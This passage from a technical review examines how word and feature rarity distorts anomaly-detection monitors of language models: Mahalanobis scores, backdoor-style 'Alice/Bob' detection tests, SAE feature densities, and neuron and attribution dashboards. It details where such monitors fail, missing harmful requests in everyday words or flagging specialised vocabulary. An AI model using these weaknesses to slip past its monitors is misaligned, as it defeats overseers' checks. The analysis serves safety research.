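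Li and colleagues could not explain why the correlation fades. The plots make this more puzzling, since the separation looks no weaker in the upper layers. One possible explanation is that such plots show the directions with the most variance, which Mahalanobis distance weights least. Rare tokens could therefore remain clearly separate in a plot even if that separation raises their scores only slightly. Context may also account for more of the variation in the upper layers. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation.

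Their other results show that the score detects grammatical errors as well as frequency. On BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error, the score based on RoBERTa's activations was higher for the faulty sentence in 83% of pairs. Errors showed up most clearly at the ninth layer of BERT, the eleventh of RoBERTa and the sixth of XLNet, all above the layers where frequency has the most influence.

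Accuracy also depended on the reference set. Fitting the Gaussian only on academic or spoken English lowered accuracy to about 80%, compared with 84% for fiction. Mixtures of up to 16 Gaussians reached at most 85%, only slightly better than a single Gaussian. This experiment measured accuracy on grammar rather than the link between scores and frequency, so it doesn't settle whether a better-fitting curve would make the scores less dependent on rarity.

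The score was much worse at detecting implausible events. One set of 120 sentence pairs from a study of human readers contrasts sentences such as "Prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime" with versions in which the prosecutors accuse sheriffs. Psychologists generally design such sentences to control for word frequency. The distance score picked out the odder sentence in 48.5% of pairs, no better than guessing, while RoBERTa's own word probabilities did so in 93.9%. The model evidently encoded the difference in plausibility, but this did not move its activations farther from the mean. This is a bad sign for safety monitoring, because a harmful request in everyday words is probably more like an implausible event than a grammatical error.

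### Evidence from current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the frequency measurement on current generative models. In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviewed research on token frequency inside models and still relied on a study of BERT for its evidence about where rare words lie. That study found that rare words occupy regions that are easier to identify and less diverse than those of common words.

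*Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) computes surprisal at every layer of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. It applies the model's output step to each layer's activations and reads off the probability of the next word. This measures how improbable the word is in its context, not how far the activation lies from a mean, so the paper is not a replication of work on distance-based scores.

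The old result may not apply unchanged to generative models. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet can use the words after a token as well as those before it, while a generative model can use only the earlier ones and must predict the next token from each activation. Its last-layer activation may therefore depend more on the frequency of the next token than on that of the token just read. Macocco and colleagues give some support for this, finding that most of the last-layer dimensions that push a model towards common words are not extreme in earlier layers. This suggests that these dimensions have a role specific to producing output.

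A replication would also have to deal with the massive activations at the first position of a text. Suppose a dimension has a standard deviation of 1 at most positions and a value of 1,000 at the first. If the reference set consists of 15-token sentences, the first tokens alone raise the pooled standard deviation in that dimension to about 250. A rare token that differs from its usual value by 4 would then be only 0.016 standard deviations away. Researchers could avoid this by leaving the first position out of the reference set.

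Mahalanobis distance itself is still in use, although nobody has measured how much it depends on token frequency in these models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on six instruction-tuned models, its AUROC for separating safe from unsafe cases ranged from 0.756 on the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 0.914 on Qwen3-8B. The higher figure is a good result for a detector that has seen no unsafe examples, but it is an average over particular safe and unsafe texts and doesn't show how much of the separation comes from vocabulary.

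Feng and colleagues' experiment with harmless Swahili conversations comes closest to measuring a rarity effect in a current safety monitor. They combined a safety classifier based on Gemma 2 9B with a Mahalanobis detector and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of harmless conversations of a familiar kind. It flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. The classifier alone flagged none, and when it was combined instead with a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model, it flagged 10.9%.

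Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set. The false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the detector still caught 44.8% of the failures it was meant to find.

Just 20 conversations can have such an effect because the formula divides the distance in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. Suppose 10,000 reference conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 21, so the distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 100 standard deviations to about 22.

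This experiment tests an unfamiliar language, which differs from the reference set in far more than token frequency. An English message containing forty drug names would probably lie much closer to normal. But the result shows that unfamiliarity alone can make a Mahalanobis monitor flag nearly every harmless case of a given kind, even when its false positive rate on familiar text is only 1%.

### Names as a surface cue

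The "Alice" and "Bob" experiment is the most detailed study of how a distance score can depend on a superficial property of the prompt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 sets of two-choice questions in the original version, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. In the addition task, for instance, a model learned to respond to prompts containing the name "Bob" by accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high. To detect this behaviour, they trained probes at every layer to predict the model's answers, fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on easy Alice questions, and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from it. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.95.

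In the later version with 32 names, the reference set used four Alice-like names, and the test set used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Every test name was new, so novelty alone could no longer separate the two groups. The original method's performance dropped significantly, although EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind much of this work, had thought the method might still perform well because a good probe should ignore the particular name in a prompt.

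Mistral failed to learn Bob's faulty rule on modular addition, the one task where the new names improved detection, yet the detectors still reached an average AUROC of 0.878. They must have separated the prompts by something other than a clear difference in behaviour, most likely the names. Mistral's fine-tuning data included names of both kinds, so the model could have learned which names belong together without learning to answer differently for each kind.

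Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which averages over all tasks don't show. On the five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC across detectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 for Mistral 7B and from 0.89 to 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about the population of cities, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. On classifying texts as positive or negative, it was close to 0.5 for both models. Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on both of these tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference in behaviour.

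Other detectors had much the same strengths and weaknesses. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which compares an activation with its nearest neighbours in the reference set instead of with a single mean. It averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, slightly better than Mahalanobis distance, but the two methods' results correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. Scores computed on SAE features gave similar results.

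The distance between the Alice and Bob prompts in the activations did predict success. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the centres of the two groups by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio doesn't reflect why the groups are apart, so a difference in names can raise it just as a difference in reasoning can.

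Johnston and colleagues did not measure token rarity, so their results apply to it only by analogy. A name, like a token's frequency, is a surface property that can change an activation whether or not the model is misbehaving.

They concluded that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better tests. EleutherAI's researchers were more pessimistic in their second progress update. They thought a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that their methods could not reliably detect, and they lowered the priority of further work on anomaly detection.

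## Rare and never-seen features in sparse autoencoders

An anomaly score can also use SAE features instead of raw activations. A person can then look up which features raised the score, but rarity affects the score more directly. This is because some SAE features fire only once in millions of tokens, whereas every number in a raw activation takes some value on every token.

### How unequal the densities are

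Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features. They counted how often features fired over 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of feature density roughly follows a bell curve, so features ten times as common as the typical one are about as numerous as features ten times as rare. The densest feature in their GPT-2 SAEs was active on about 40% of tokens. They treated a feature as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens, so the lowest density is in effect one in 10 million. The range spans a factor of about four million.

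Other papers describe the same kind of data with Zipf's law. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a Zipf curve to SAEs published by Gao and colleagues. The fit was very good overall (R² = 0.982) and even closer between ranks 100 and 20,000 (R² = 0.996), but features ranked beyond 20,000 were rarer than the curve predicts. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern on Gemma 2 2B. In the middle of the ranking, density fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, and then dropped more steeply. Their sample was only 100,000 tokens, in which a feature with a density of one in a million has a 90% chance of never firing.

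The bell curve and the Zipf curve are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ at the rare end. Under Zipf's law, the number of features keeps rising as they get rarer, while under a bell curve it falls again below the peak. A bell curve would produce the shortfall among the rarest features. Anyone who extended the Zipf curve to those features would overestimate how often they fire, and so how likely a reference set is to contain them.

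In the most recent measurement, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Latent Terms*) trained SAEs on search models, which match documents to queries. They treated the features as words in BM25, a standard search formula that gives rarer terms more weight. This worked well, which they attribute to the features' roughly Zipfian frequencies. The fit to Zipf's law is loose, because a group of top-ranked features fires extremely often and the frequency curve for the rest is flatter than the one for words.

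Clavié and colleagues also had a language model sort the 32,768 features by type and checked 500 of its decisions by hand. Most features respond to a broad topic, such as archaeology, and about 10% to a narrow concept, such as buying. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", whatever the context. A feature of this last type is about as rare as its word. The proportions may well differ in models that generate text.

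At the dense end, some features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. This density comes from the model's own activations and is not a training failure, even though SAEs are designed so that few features fire at once. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned hardly any dense features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, the new SAE still learned dense features.

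Many dense features have mundane functions. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote output words that begin with a certain letter, or help regulate how certain the model's prediction is. Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which the SAE uses to cover the two halves of a single line. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a feature, active on about 20% of tokens, that responds most strongly to repetitive text such as series of dates or chess notation. The pharmacist's forty prescriptions might well activate it, but a feature that common can hardly make a message look anomalous.

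### Why a rare feature makes a large spike

Suppose a feature is either on (1) or off (0) and has density *p*. Its mean is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). To put features on a common scale, a monitor subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. When the feature fires, its standardised score is

(1 − *p*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)] = √[(1 − *p*)/*p*]

When it is silent, the score is −√[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is close to zero for a rare feature.

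| Density | Score when the feature fires | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 9,999 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 999,999 |

The squared score of (1 − *p*)/*p* is the same expression as the previous section's upper limit on the distance of a rare group of tokens. An on-off feature reaches that limit because its values do not vary within the "on" or "off" group.

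Averaged over all tokens, the squared score is

*p* × (1 − *p*)/*p* + (1 − *p*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1

A feature adds 1 to the total on average, whatever its density, but a rare feature's contribution comes in a few very large amounts instead of many small ones.

This matters because a monitor flags the highest totals. An SAE might have 10,000 features of density 0.01 and 10,000 of density 0.0001, all firing independently, with their squared scores added up for each token. The common features contribute 10,000, give or take 1,000, because about 100 of them fire on every token. The rare features also contribute 10,000 on average, but each firing adds about 10,000, and the number of firings varies a lot around its average of one. On 37% of tokens no rare feature fires, and the total is about 10,000. On 1.9% of tokens four or more fire, and the total is about 50,000 or higher.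 A threshold of 45,000 would flag this 1.9%, and variation in the common features' contribution would have practically no effect on which tokens are flagged.

Real features also vary in strength when they fire, which lowers the score. If the standard deviation of a feature's non-zero values is as large as their mean, a firing of average strength at a density of 0.0001 scores about 71 instead of 100. The score still grows with the inverse square root of the density.

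Johnston and colleagues tried a score of this kind in their experiments with "Alice" and "Bob" prompts. It is a Mahalanobis distance on SAE features that treats the features as independent, so it amounts to a sum of squared standardised scores. On Llama 3.1 8B its average AUROC was 0.729, against 0.741 for the ordinary distance on raw activations, so the spikes evidently did not ruin the ranking. But all the test prompts for a task had the same format, so rare features should have fired by chance about as often on Alice prompts as on Bob prompts, and noise that affects both groups equally lowers AUROC only a little. In ordinary traffic, where one user asks about drug interactions and the next about football, the noise would affect some messages more than others.

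### Features the reference set never contained

A feature that never fires in the reference set has an estimated density of zero, so the formula for its score divides by zero. Johnston and colleagues also tested a detector that uses only such features. Their "L0 distance" is the number of features that fire on a test example but never fired on the trusted data (the easy Alice questions), regardless of how strongly they fire.

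The count did about as well as much more complex scores, with an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama. It was nearly perfect on addition (0.998) and multiplication (0.999). It was at chance on two of the non-arithmetic tasks, where Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

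The count also did slightly better on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer (0.747) than on those where they give different answers (0.715). So it was not simply detecting wrong answers, and it too may have been reacting to the names.

How many "new" features should a harmless message contain? If a feature has density *p*, the chance that it is absent from *N* reference tokens is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that it fires at least once in *n* new tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of features that do both is the sum over all features of

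(1 − *p*)^*N* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

The formula assumes that a feature fires independently on each token, with the same density in the new text as in the reference set. Different features can depend on one another, because this does not change the expected number.

With a reference set of a million tokens and a message of 1,000 tokens, 20,000 features of equal density give these results:

| Density | Chance of being absent from the reference set | Chance of firing in the message | Expected "new" features |
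|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically 0 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.1% | 7.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.001% | 0.2 |

So an ordinary message may contain about seven features that are absent from the monitor's reference set. Features with densities close to 1/*N* are the most likely to cause this problem, because they are rare enough to be missing from the reference set but common enough to turn up later. Denser features are already in the set, and much rarer ones hardly ever fire.

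For *F* features of any densities, the expected number of new features in a message cannot exceed *Fn*/(*eN*), where *e* is about 2.718. Ten times as much reference text lowers this ceiling by a factor of ten, while a larger SAE raises it. For an SAE with 16 million features, the ceiling in the example would be almost 5,900 new features per message. Gao and colleagues also found that the typical feature becomes rarer as the SAE grows, if the number of active features per token stays the same.

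Longer messages also tend to contain more new features. In the example with a density of one in a million, a harmless document of 10,000 tokens would contain about 73. A monitor with a fixed threshold on the raw count would therefore flag long documents first. This was not a problem in the Alice and Bob experiment because the questions were short and uniform.

### Estimating the count without knowing the densities

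The formula requires every feature's true density, which nobody knows for features that have rarely fired. I. J. Good and Alan Turing's method for estimating the frequency of unseen species and words avoids this problem because it uses only the number of features that fired exactly once in the reference set.

A feature with density *p* fires exactly once in *N* tokens with probability *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). It is absent from *N* tokens and then fires on the next one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. For rare features, the second probability is almost exactly the first divided by *N*, whatever *p* is. The expected number of new features on the next token is the sum of the second probability over all features, so it is about the number of features seen exactly once, divided by *N*.

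In the example with 20,000 features of density one in a million, about 7,360 should fire exactly once in the reference set. Dividing that count by the million tokens in the set and multiplying by the 1,000 tokens in the message gives 7.4 new features, which matches the formula. This works when the message is much shorter than the reference set. For longer texts it overestimates, because each feature can be new only once.

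Real text breaks the independence assumption. A feature for a drug name may fire ten times in one message and in no other. Suppose each of the 20,000 features keeps its density of one in a million but always fires in bursts of ten, and the reference set consists of 1,000 messages of 1,000 tokens each. Each feature occurs in one message out of 10,000, so about 90% of the features are missing from the reference set. A new message contains 1.8 of these missing features on average, but the Good–Turing estimate would be zero because no feature fires exactly once.

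Counting messages instead of tokens corrects the estimate. In this example, about 1,810 features occur in exactly one reference message, and dividing by 1,000 messages gives the correct answer, 1.8. Chance novelty is still a problem when features cluster, but the worst case shifts to somewhat more common features, those that occur in about one message per reference set.

New features may also be spread very unevenly across messages, even if the average is seven. Rare features on related subjects tend to fire together, so most everyday messages may contain no new features while a list of forty prescriptions contains dozens. False alarms would then fall mainly on pharmacists and other people with specialised vocabulary.

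### Concepts the SAE never learned

The opposite error is for an SAE to have no feature for a concept. Nothing then fires when the concept occurs, so neither a standardised score nor a count of new features detects it. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, because an SAE is trained to minimise its average error in reconstructing activations, and a concept that occurs once in a million tokens hardly affects that average.

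Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, calculate how much rarity slows learning. With plain gradient descent, the update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. If that frequency is inversely proportional to the feature's frequency rank in a dictionary of 16,384 features, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. With Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, it takes at least 128 times as long, under simplifying assumptions.

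Their own method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to cancel out the effect of frequency. They tested it on synthetic data, where the true features are known, and gave every method as many dictionary entries as there were features. BeFOND was better than all the standard SAEs at detecting the rarest quarter of features, so at least some of the features that standard SAEs miss can be detected. BeFOND needs more computation because it takes several steps to work out which features are active on each token.

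*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds synthetic activations from 16,384 known features with unequal frequencies. It recommends testing SAEs with only 4,096 entries, because SAEs for real language models always have fewer entries than the model has features. An SAE of this size cannot give each feature its own entry, and its entries tend to become mixtures of features. The best one reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases caught. Simple probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974.

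The rarest feature in the benchmark is set to fire on one sample in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as the one-in-a-million features in the examples above. Success on the benchmark's rarest quarter therefore shows little about features that rare.

Adding more entries may not solve the problem. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses the case where a common concept is so varied that each additional entry describes it a little better. The SAE may then keep using new entries for common concepts and discover rare ones only slowly. If a concept's frequency falls as its rank to the power −(1 + α), and the error on it falls as its number of entries to the power −β, with β smaller than α, the number of concepts discovered grows only as the dictionary size to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large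 covers only 5.6 times as many concepts. Nobody knows the true values for large models, and the effect nearly disappears when β is close to α.

The amount of training text also limits which rare concepts an SAE can learn. Peter and Søgaard trained their SAEs on 50 million tokens, in which a concept that occurs on average once every 10 million tokens would appear about five times. The chance that this concept doesn't appear in a particular 10 million tokens is 37%. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens, so a feature that had correctly learned the concept could count as dead. Their training procedure then adjusts dead features to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE is missing, which may pull the feature away from its concept. Up to 90% of the features in their experiments died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest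 SAE with countermeasures.

A feature can also fail to fire on some examples of the concept it seems to represent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for words that start with "s" that doesn't fire on "short" and "small", because more specific features fire on those words instead. This failure, called absorption, happens because the training objective penalises active features, and one specific feature incurs a smaller penalty than a general and a specific one together. Jin and colleagues prove that two common ways of enforcing sparsity favour absorption whenever the reconstruction is equally good.

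Absorption could cause a monitor both to miss dangerous requests and to flag harmless ones. Suppose developers monitor a general feature for toxic substances. If a particular poison has its own feature, the general one may not activate when somebody asks about that poison. The name of a harmless drug may also have its own rare feature, and if that feature is absent from the reference set, a pharmacist's message about the drug could look new.

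If an SAE has not learned a concept that the model represents, part of the concept may appear in features for related concepts. The rest remains in the reconstruction error, the difference between the original activation and the SAE's version of it. This error is considerable even in very large SAEs. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A distance score computed on raw activations can still reflect what the SAE leaves out.

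The Alice and Bob results suggest that a monitor can sometimes detect a behaviour even when the SAE has no feature for it. Johnston and colleagues used SAEs trained on the original Llama model, before fine-tuning had taught it Bob's rules, so no feature could have been dedicated to those rules. The count of new features still worked on arithmetic, presumably because Bob prompts activated existing features that easy Alice questions had not. This method can detect an unfamiliar behaviour if it activates features that normal text does not, but the count stays at zero if the behaviour only combines familiar features in a new way.

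### Are rare features less reliable?

A monitor could ignore rare features if they were mostly noise, and there are reasons to suspect that they are worse than common ones. Ayonrinde proposes a feedback loop in which a little-used feature receives few updates, becomes less useful and fires even less, until it stops firing altogether. This would explain the shortfall at the rare end of the density curve, but the shortfall alone doesn't show that the surviving rare features are poor.

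Gao and colleagues point out that a feature's label can be too broad, which misleads people who rely on it even when nothing is wrong with the feature itself. For example, a feature may fire only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but be labeled as a feature for "stop". The label covers every case where the feature fires, but also many where it doesn't. This mistake becomes more serious as features become rarer and more specific.

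In the same study, however, simple word patterns generally explained features best when the SAE had many features and few were active at a time, conditions that also make individual features rare. Very dense features can also be hard to interpret. For example, the GPT-2 feature for repetitive text makes sense at its strongest activations, but a random sample of its activations looks unrelated to repetition.

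In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They had a language model label the features, then tested how well each label predicted when its feature would fire. For some features, they could not find the 100 positive examples the test called for, even among 500,000 tokens. These features did not score systematically worse than the others.

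This is only indirect evidence that rarity does no harm, because a shortage of strong examples only roughly indicates low density. The scores were also poor overall. Nearly half the features scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing in a balanced test, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75. With so many labels failing, a moderate effect of rarity would be hard to see. On the other hand, guessing is less likely to produce a high F1 score when a test has few positive examples, so one might have expected features with few examples to score worse even if they were equally good.

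The evidence is too thin to justify treating rare features as junk. A firmer objection is that a monitor cannot estimate their standardised scores precisely, even when a feature has learned its concept perfectly. If a feature fires once in a million reference tokens, the 95% confidence interval for its true density runs from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000, so its standardised score when it fires could be anything from about 420 to 6,300. Excluding features below a minimum density from the score would avoid such numbers, but the monitor would then ignore whatever those features detect.

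## Dashboards that rank components by activation or attribution

A dashboard ranks some components highest even when the message is harmless, so the ranking rule largely determines what an investigator looks at. If the rule is unusually strong activation, components that respond to rare words can rise to the top. Rarity affects the ranking less directly when components are ranked by their estimated influence on the output.

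### Activation relative to a neuron's own extremes

Monitor, a tool the research lab Transluce released in October 2024, lists the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that stand out on a prompt, each with a short description. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce produced descriptions for all 458,752 neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks.

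One of Monitor's two ranking rules divides a neuron's activation by its 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile, the value that the neuron exceeds on only one token in 100,000. This puts neurons with different typical activations on a common scale. But the ratio only measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron and doesn't take the model's output into account, so the neurons at the top of a dashboard sorted by this ratio may not be the most important ones.

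Unusual activations are also common. On each token of ordinary text, an average of 4.6 of the 458,752 neurons exceed their own quantile, so a 200-token message contains about 900 of these activations, whatever its topic.

The ratio also favors neurons that respond to rare words. Suppose two neurons stay below 0.5 on most text, and each reaches 4 on one particular word. The first neuron's word occurs once in 10,000 tokens, so its occurrences fill the top 1 in 100,000 of that neuron's activations. The divisor is therefore 4 and the ratio is 1. The second neuron's word occurs once in 10 million tokens, so its occurrences fill only a hundredth of that top group. Other text then sets the divisor, which is at most 0.5, and the ratio is at least 8. The second neuron ranks far higher, although both respond equally strongly to their words.

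How often this happens depends on how selective real neurons are. Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that are active on text unrelated to the Bible. A neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated things will usually have a higher divisor, which limits the ratio for any one rare word.

SAE features are more selective and are zero on most tokens, so the rule can fail completely for them. If a feature is active on fewer than one token in 100,000, its 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile is zero and the ratio is undefined. Some features are active far less often than that, as the previous section showed.

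The ratio becomes unstable before that point. The table assumes that a feature's firing strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones.

| Feature density | Position of the divisor among the feature's firings | Ratio for a firing of average strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9th percentile | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90th percentile | 0.43 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50th percentile | 1.4 |
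| 1 in 90,000 | 10th percentile | 9.5 |
| 1 in 200,000 | none (the quantile is zero) | undefined |

An average firing of the feature with a density of 1 in 90,000 scores about 65 times as high as an average firing of the one with a density of 1 in 100. For features with a density below 1 in 100,000, the score depends on how the software handles division by zero. Returning infinity puts every such feature that fires at the top of the list, while discarding the result keeps them all off it. Monitor avoided this problem because it ranked neurons, but a developer who applied its rule to SAE features would run into it.

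### Activation multiplied by gradient

Monitor's other rule is a form of attribution. It multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, the rate at which a chosen output changes as the activation rises. If the activation is 3 and each additional unit would raise the log-probability of the model's next word by 0.02, the score is 0.06. The score estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

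Frequency does not appear in this formula. A neuron that responds only to "apixaban" scores zero if it has no influence on the chosen output, however unusual its activation is. In the pharmacist's conversation it may still rank high, because the model uses the drug names to put them in order. That ranking would be correct but would not indicate whether the request is harmful.

The two rules can produce quite different lists. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution can have activations outside their own top percentile. Transluce searched a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text for the passages where each neuron was most active, then had a language model describe what those passages had in common. The descriptions are less reliable for neurons with high attribution but lower activation, because they may not cover the moderate activations at which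 these neurons influence an answer.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later Transluce paper, uses attribution to find the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", the highest-scoring neuron at the subject responds to plural subjects in English when its activation is negative. The automatic description of its positive side is about the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can", and the description of its negative side mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". An investigator could not learn from either description that the neuron tracks plurals.

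Arora and colleagues also show how the choice of baseline affects an attribution score. For some tests, they used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. They scored each neuron by multiplying the gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences. Anything that affects the neuron equally in both sentences cancels out. If both contained "apixaban", a neuron that responded only to that word would score zero.

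Real conversations rarely come with a matching sentence to use as a baseline. Without one, Arora and colleagues use zero. Their attribution then has the same activation-times-gradient form as Monitor's rule, though they compute the gradient differently. It counts a neuron's entire activation, including any part that comes from a rare word.

They applied this version to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined value of the model's top five outputs. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations in any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer.

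Attribution had evidently found neurons that matter to the answer. But the choice of 23 out of 257 depended on their descriptions, and a description of one rare word is often easier to understand than one of a broad grammatical pattern. A person who picks the most readable entries may therefore favour rare components even if the score does not.

### OpenAI's attribution to SAE features

OpenAI researchers apply attribution to SAE features to find out why a model sometimes misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with a prompt to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes an acceptable one. For feature *i* at token *t* of the prompt, the score is

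*δ* = −(*g*ₜ · *d*ᵢ) × ((*a*ₜ − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

Here *a*ₜ is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over a large set of prompts, and *d*ᵢ is the direction the SAE uses to write feature *i* into an activation. The gradient *g*ₜ measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation. A positive score means the activation's difference from the average along *d*ᵢ made the answer more likely.

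The formula measures how far the activation extends along each feature's direction, without using the part of the SAE that switches features on and off. A rare feature can therefore have a non-zero score on a token where the SAE would leave it at zero, which avoids the division by zero in the quantile rule. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with two million features, whose directions inevitably overlap, so a feature can get credit for an activation that another feature explains better.

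Subtracting the average favours rare features only slightly, much less than standardising does. When one of the on-off features from the previous section fires, it exceeds its average by 1 − *p*, where *p* is its density. This difference is 0.6 for a feature active on 40% of tokens and 0.9999 for one active on 0.01%, whereas their standardised scores were 1.2 and 100.

The gradient then removes features that, by a straight-line estimate, have no influence on the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that this estimate is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the average and the actual activation. It can fail badly when an effect levels off. For example, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0.5 at *x* = 0 to 0.998 at *x* = 6, where it is almost flat. Multiplying the gradient at 6 by the departure of 6 gives an estimate of 0.015, but the true difference is 0.498.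 A strongly active feature, rare or common, could therefore drop far down the list.

Other methods try to reduce this error. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the baseline and the actual activation. RelP, which Arora and colleagues prefer, replaces the model's curved functions with straight-line ones that match them on the given input, then computes the gradient. In their tests, RelP usually found the relevant neurons better than integrated gradients did, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten.

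OpenAI's method next averages each feature's scores over all tokens of the prompt, so a feature that fires on only one token out of 400 keeps 1/400 of its score on that token. This lowers the scores of features that fire only on an isolated rare word. But the reduction depends on how often a feature fires in the prompt, not on how often it fires in ordinary text. A feature for drug names that fires on 40 of the pharmacist's 400 tokens would keep a tenth of its score, even if it almost never fires in other conversations.

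### What the paired answer cancels

To isolate the bad behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the bad one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. With *g*′ₜ as the gradient for the acceptable answer, the difference is

−((*g*ₜ − *g*′ₜ) · *d*ᵢ) × ((*a*ₜ − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

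If a feature makes both answers more likely to the same degree, it scores zero, however rare it is. Otherwise its score is its departure from average multiplied by the difference in its gradient between the two answers. For instance, a feature with a departure of 10 and a gradient difference of 0.02 scores 0.2, twice as much as a feature with a departure of 1 and a gradient difference of 0.1. This ranking is right if the 0.02 is a real effect, because the first feature did contribute more. But if the 0.02 comes from an accidental difference in wording between the two answers, the large departure has magnified noise.

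Arora and colleagues used paired sentences with different prompts, which cancels any activation that both prompts share. OpenAI's pairs change the answer instead, so a large departure caused by a rare word in the prompt stays in the formula.

Improbable words in the answer also get extra weight, because the gradient of the loss is larger for them. This gradient contains a factor of 0.99 for a word with a probability of 1% and 0.01 for a word with a probability of 99%. The loss on an answer adds up over its words, so a surprising drug name in only one of the two answers could account for much of the difference between them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers the model itself produced, since the aim is to explain what caused them. Such answers should also contain fewer words that are very improbable under the model than answers someone else wrote.

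Finally, the method averages over many pairs. With 35 pairs, averaging shrinks random differences in the gradient to about 17% of their original size for a feature that is active in every prompt. For a feature active in only one prompt, it shrinks the single random difference to about 3%. The rarer feature would need a random difference about six times as large to rank as high by chance, or about twelve times as large with 148 pairs. Averaging therefore protects against accidental spikes, but it gives equally little weight to a rare feature that did cause the bad answer to one prompt.

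### The two case studies

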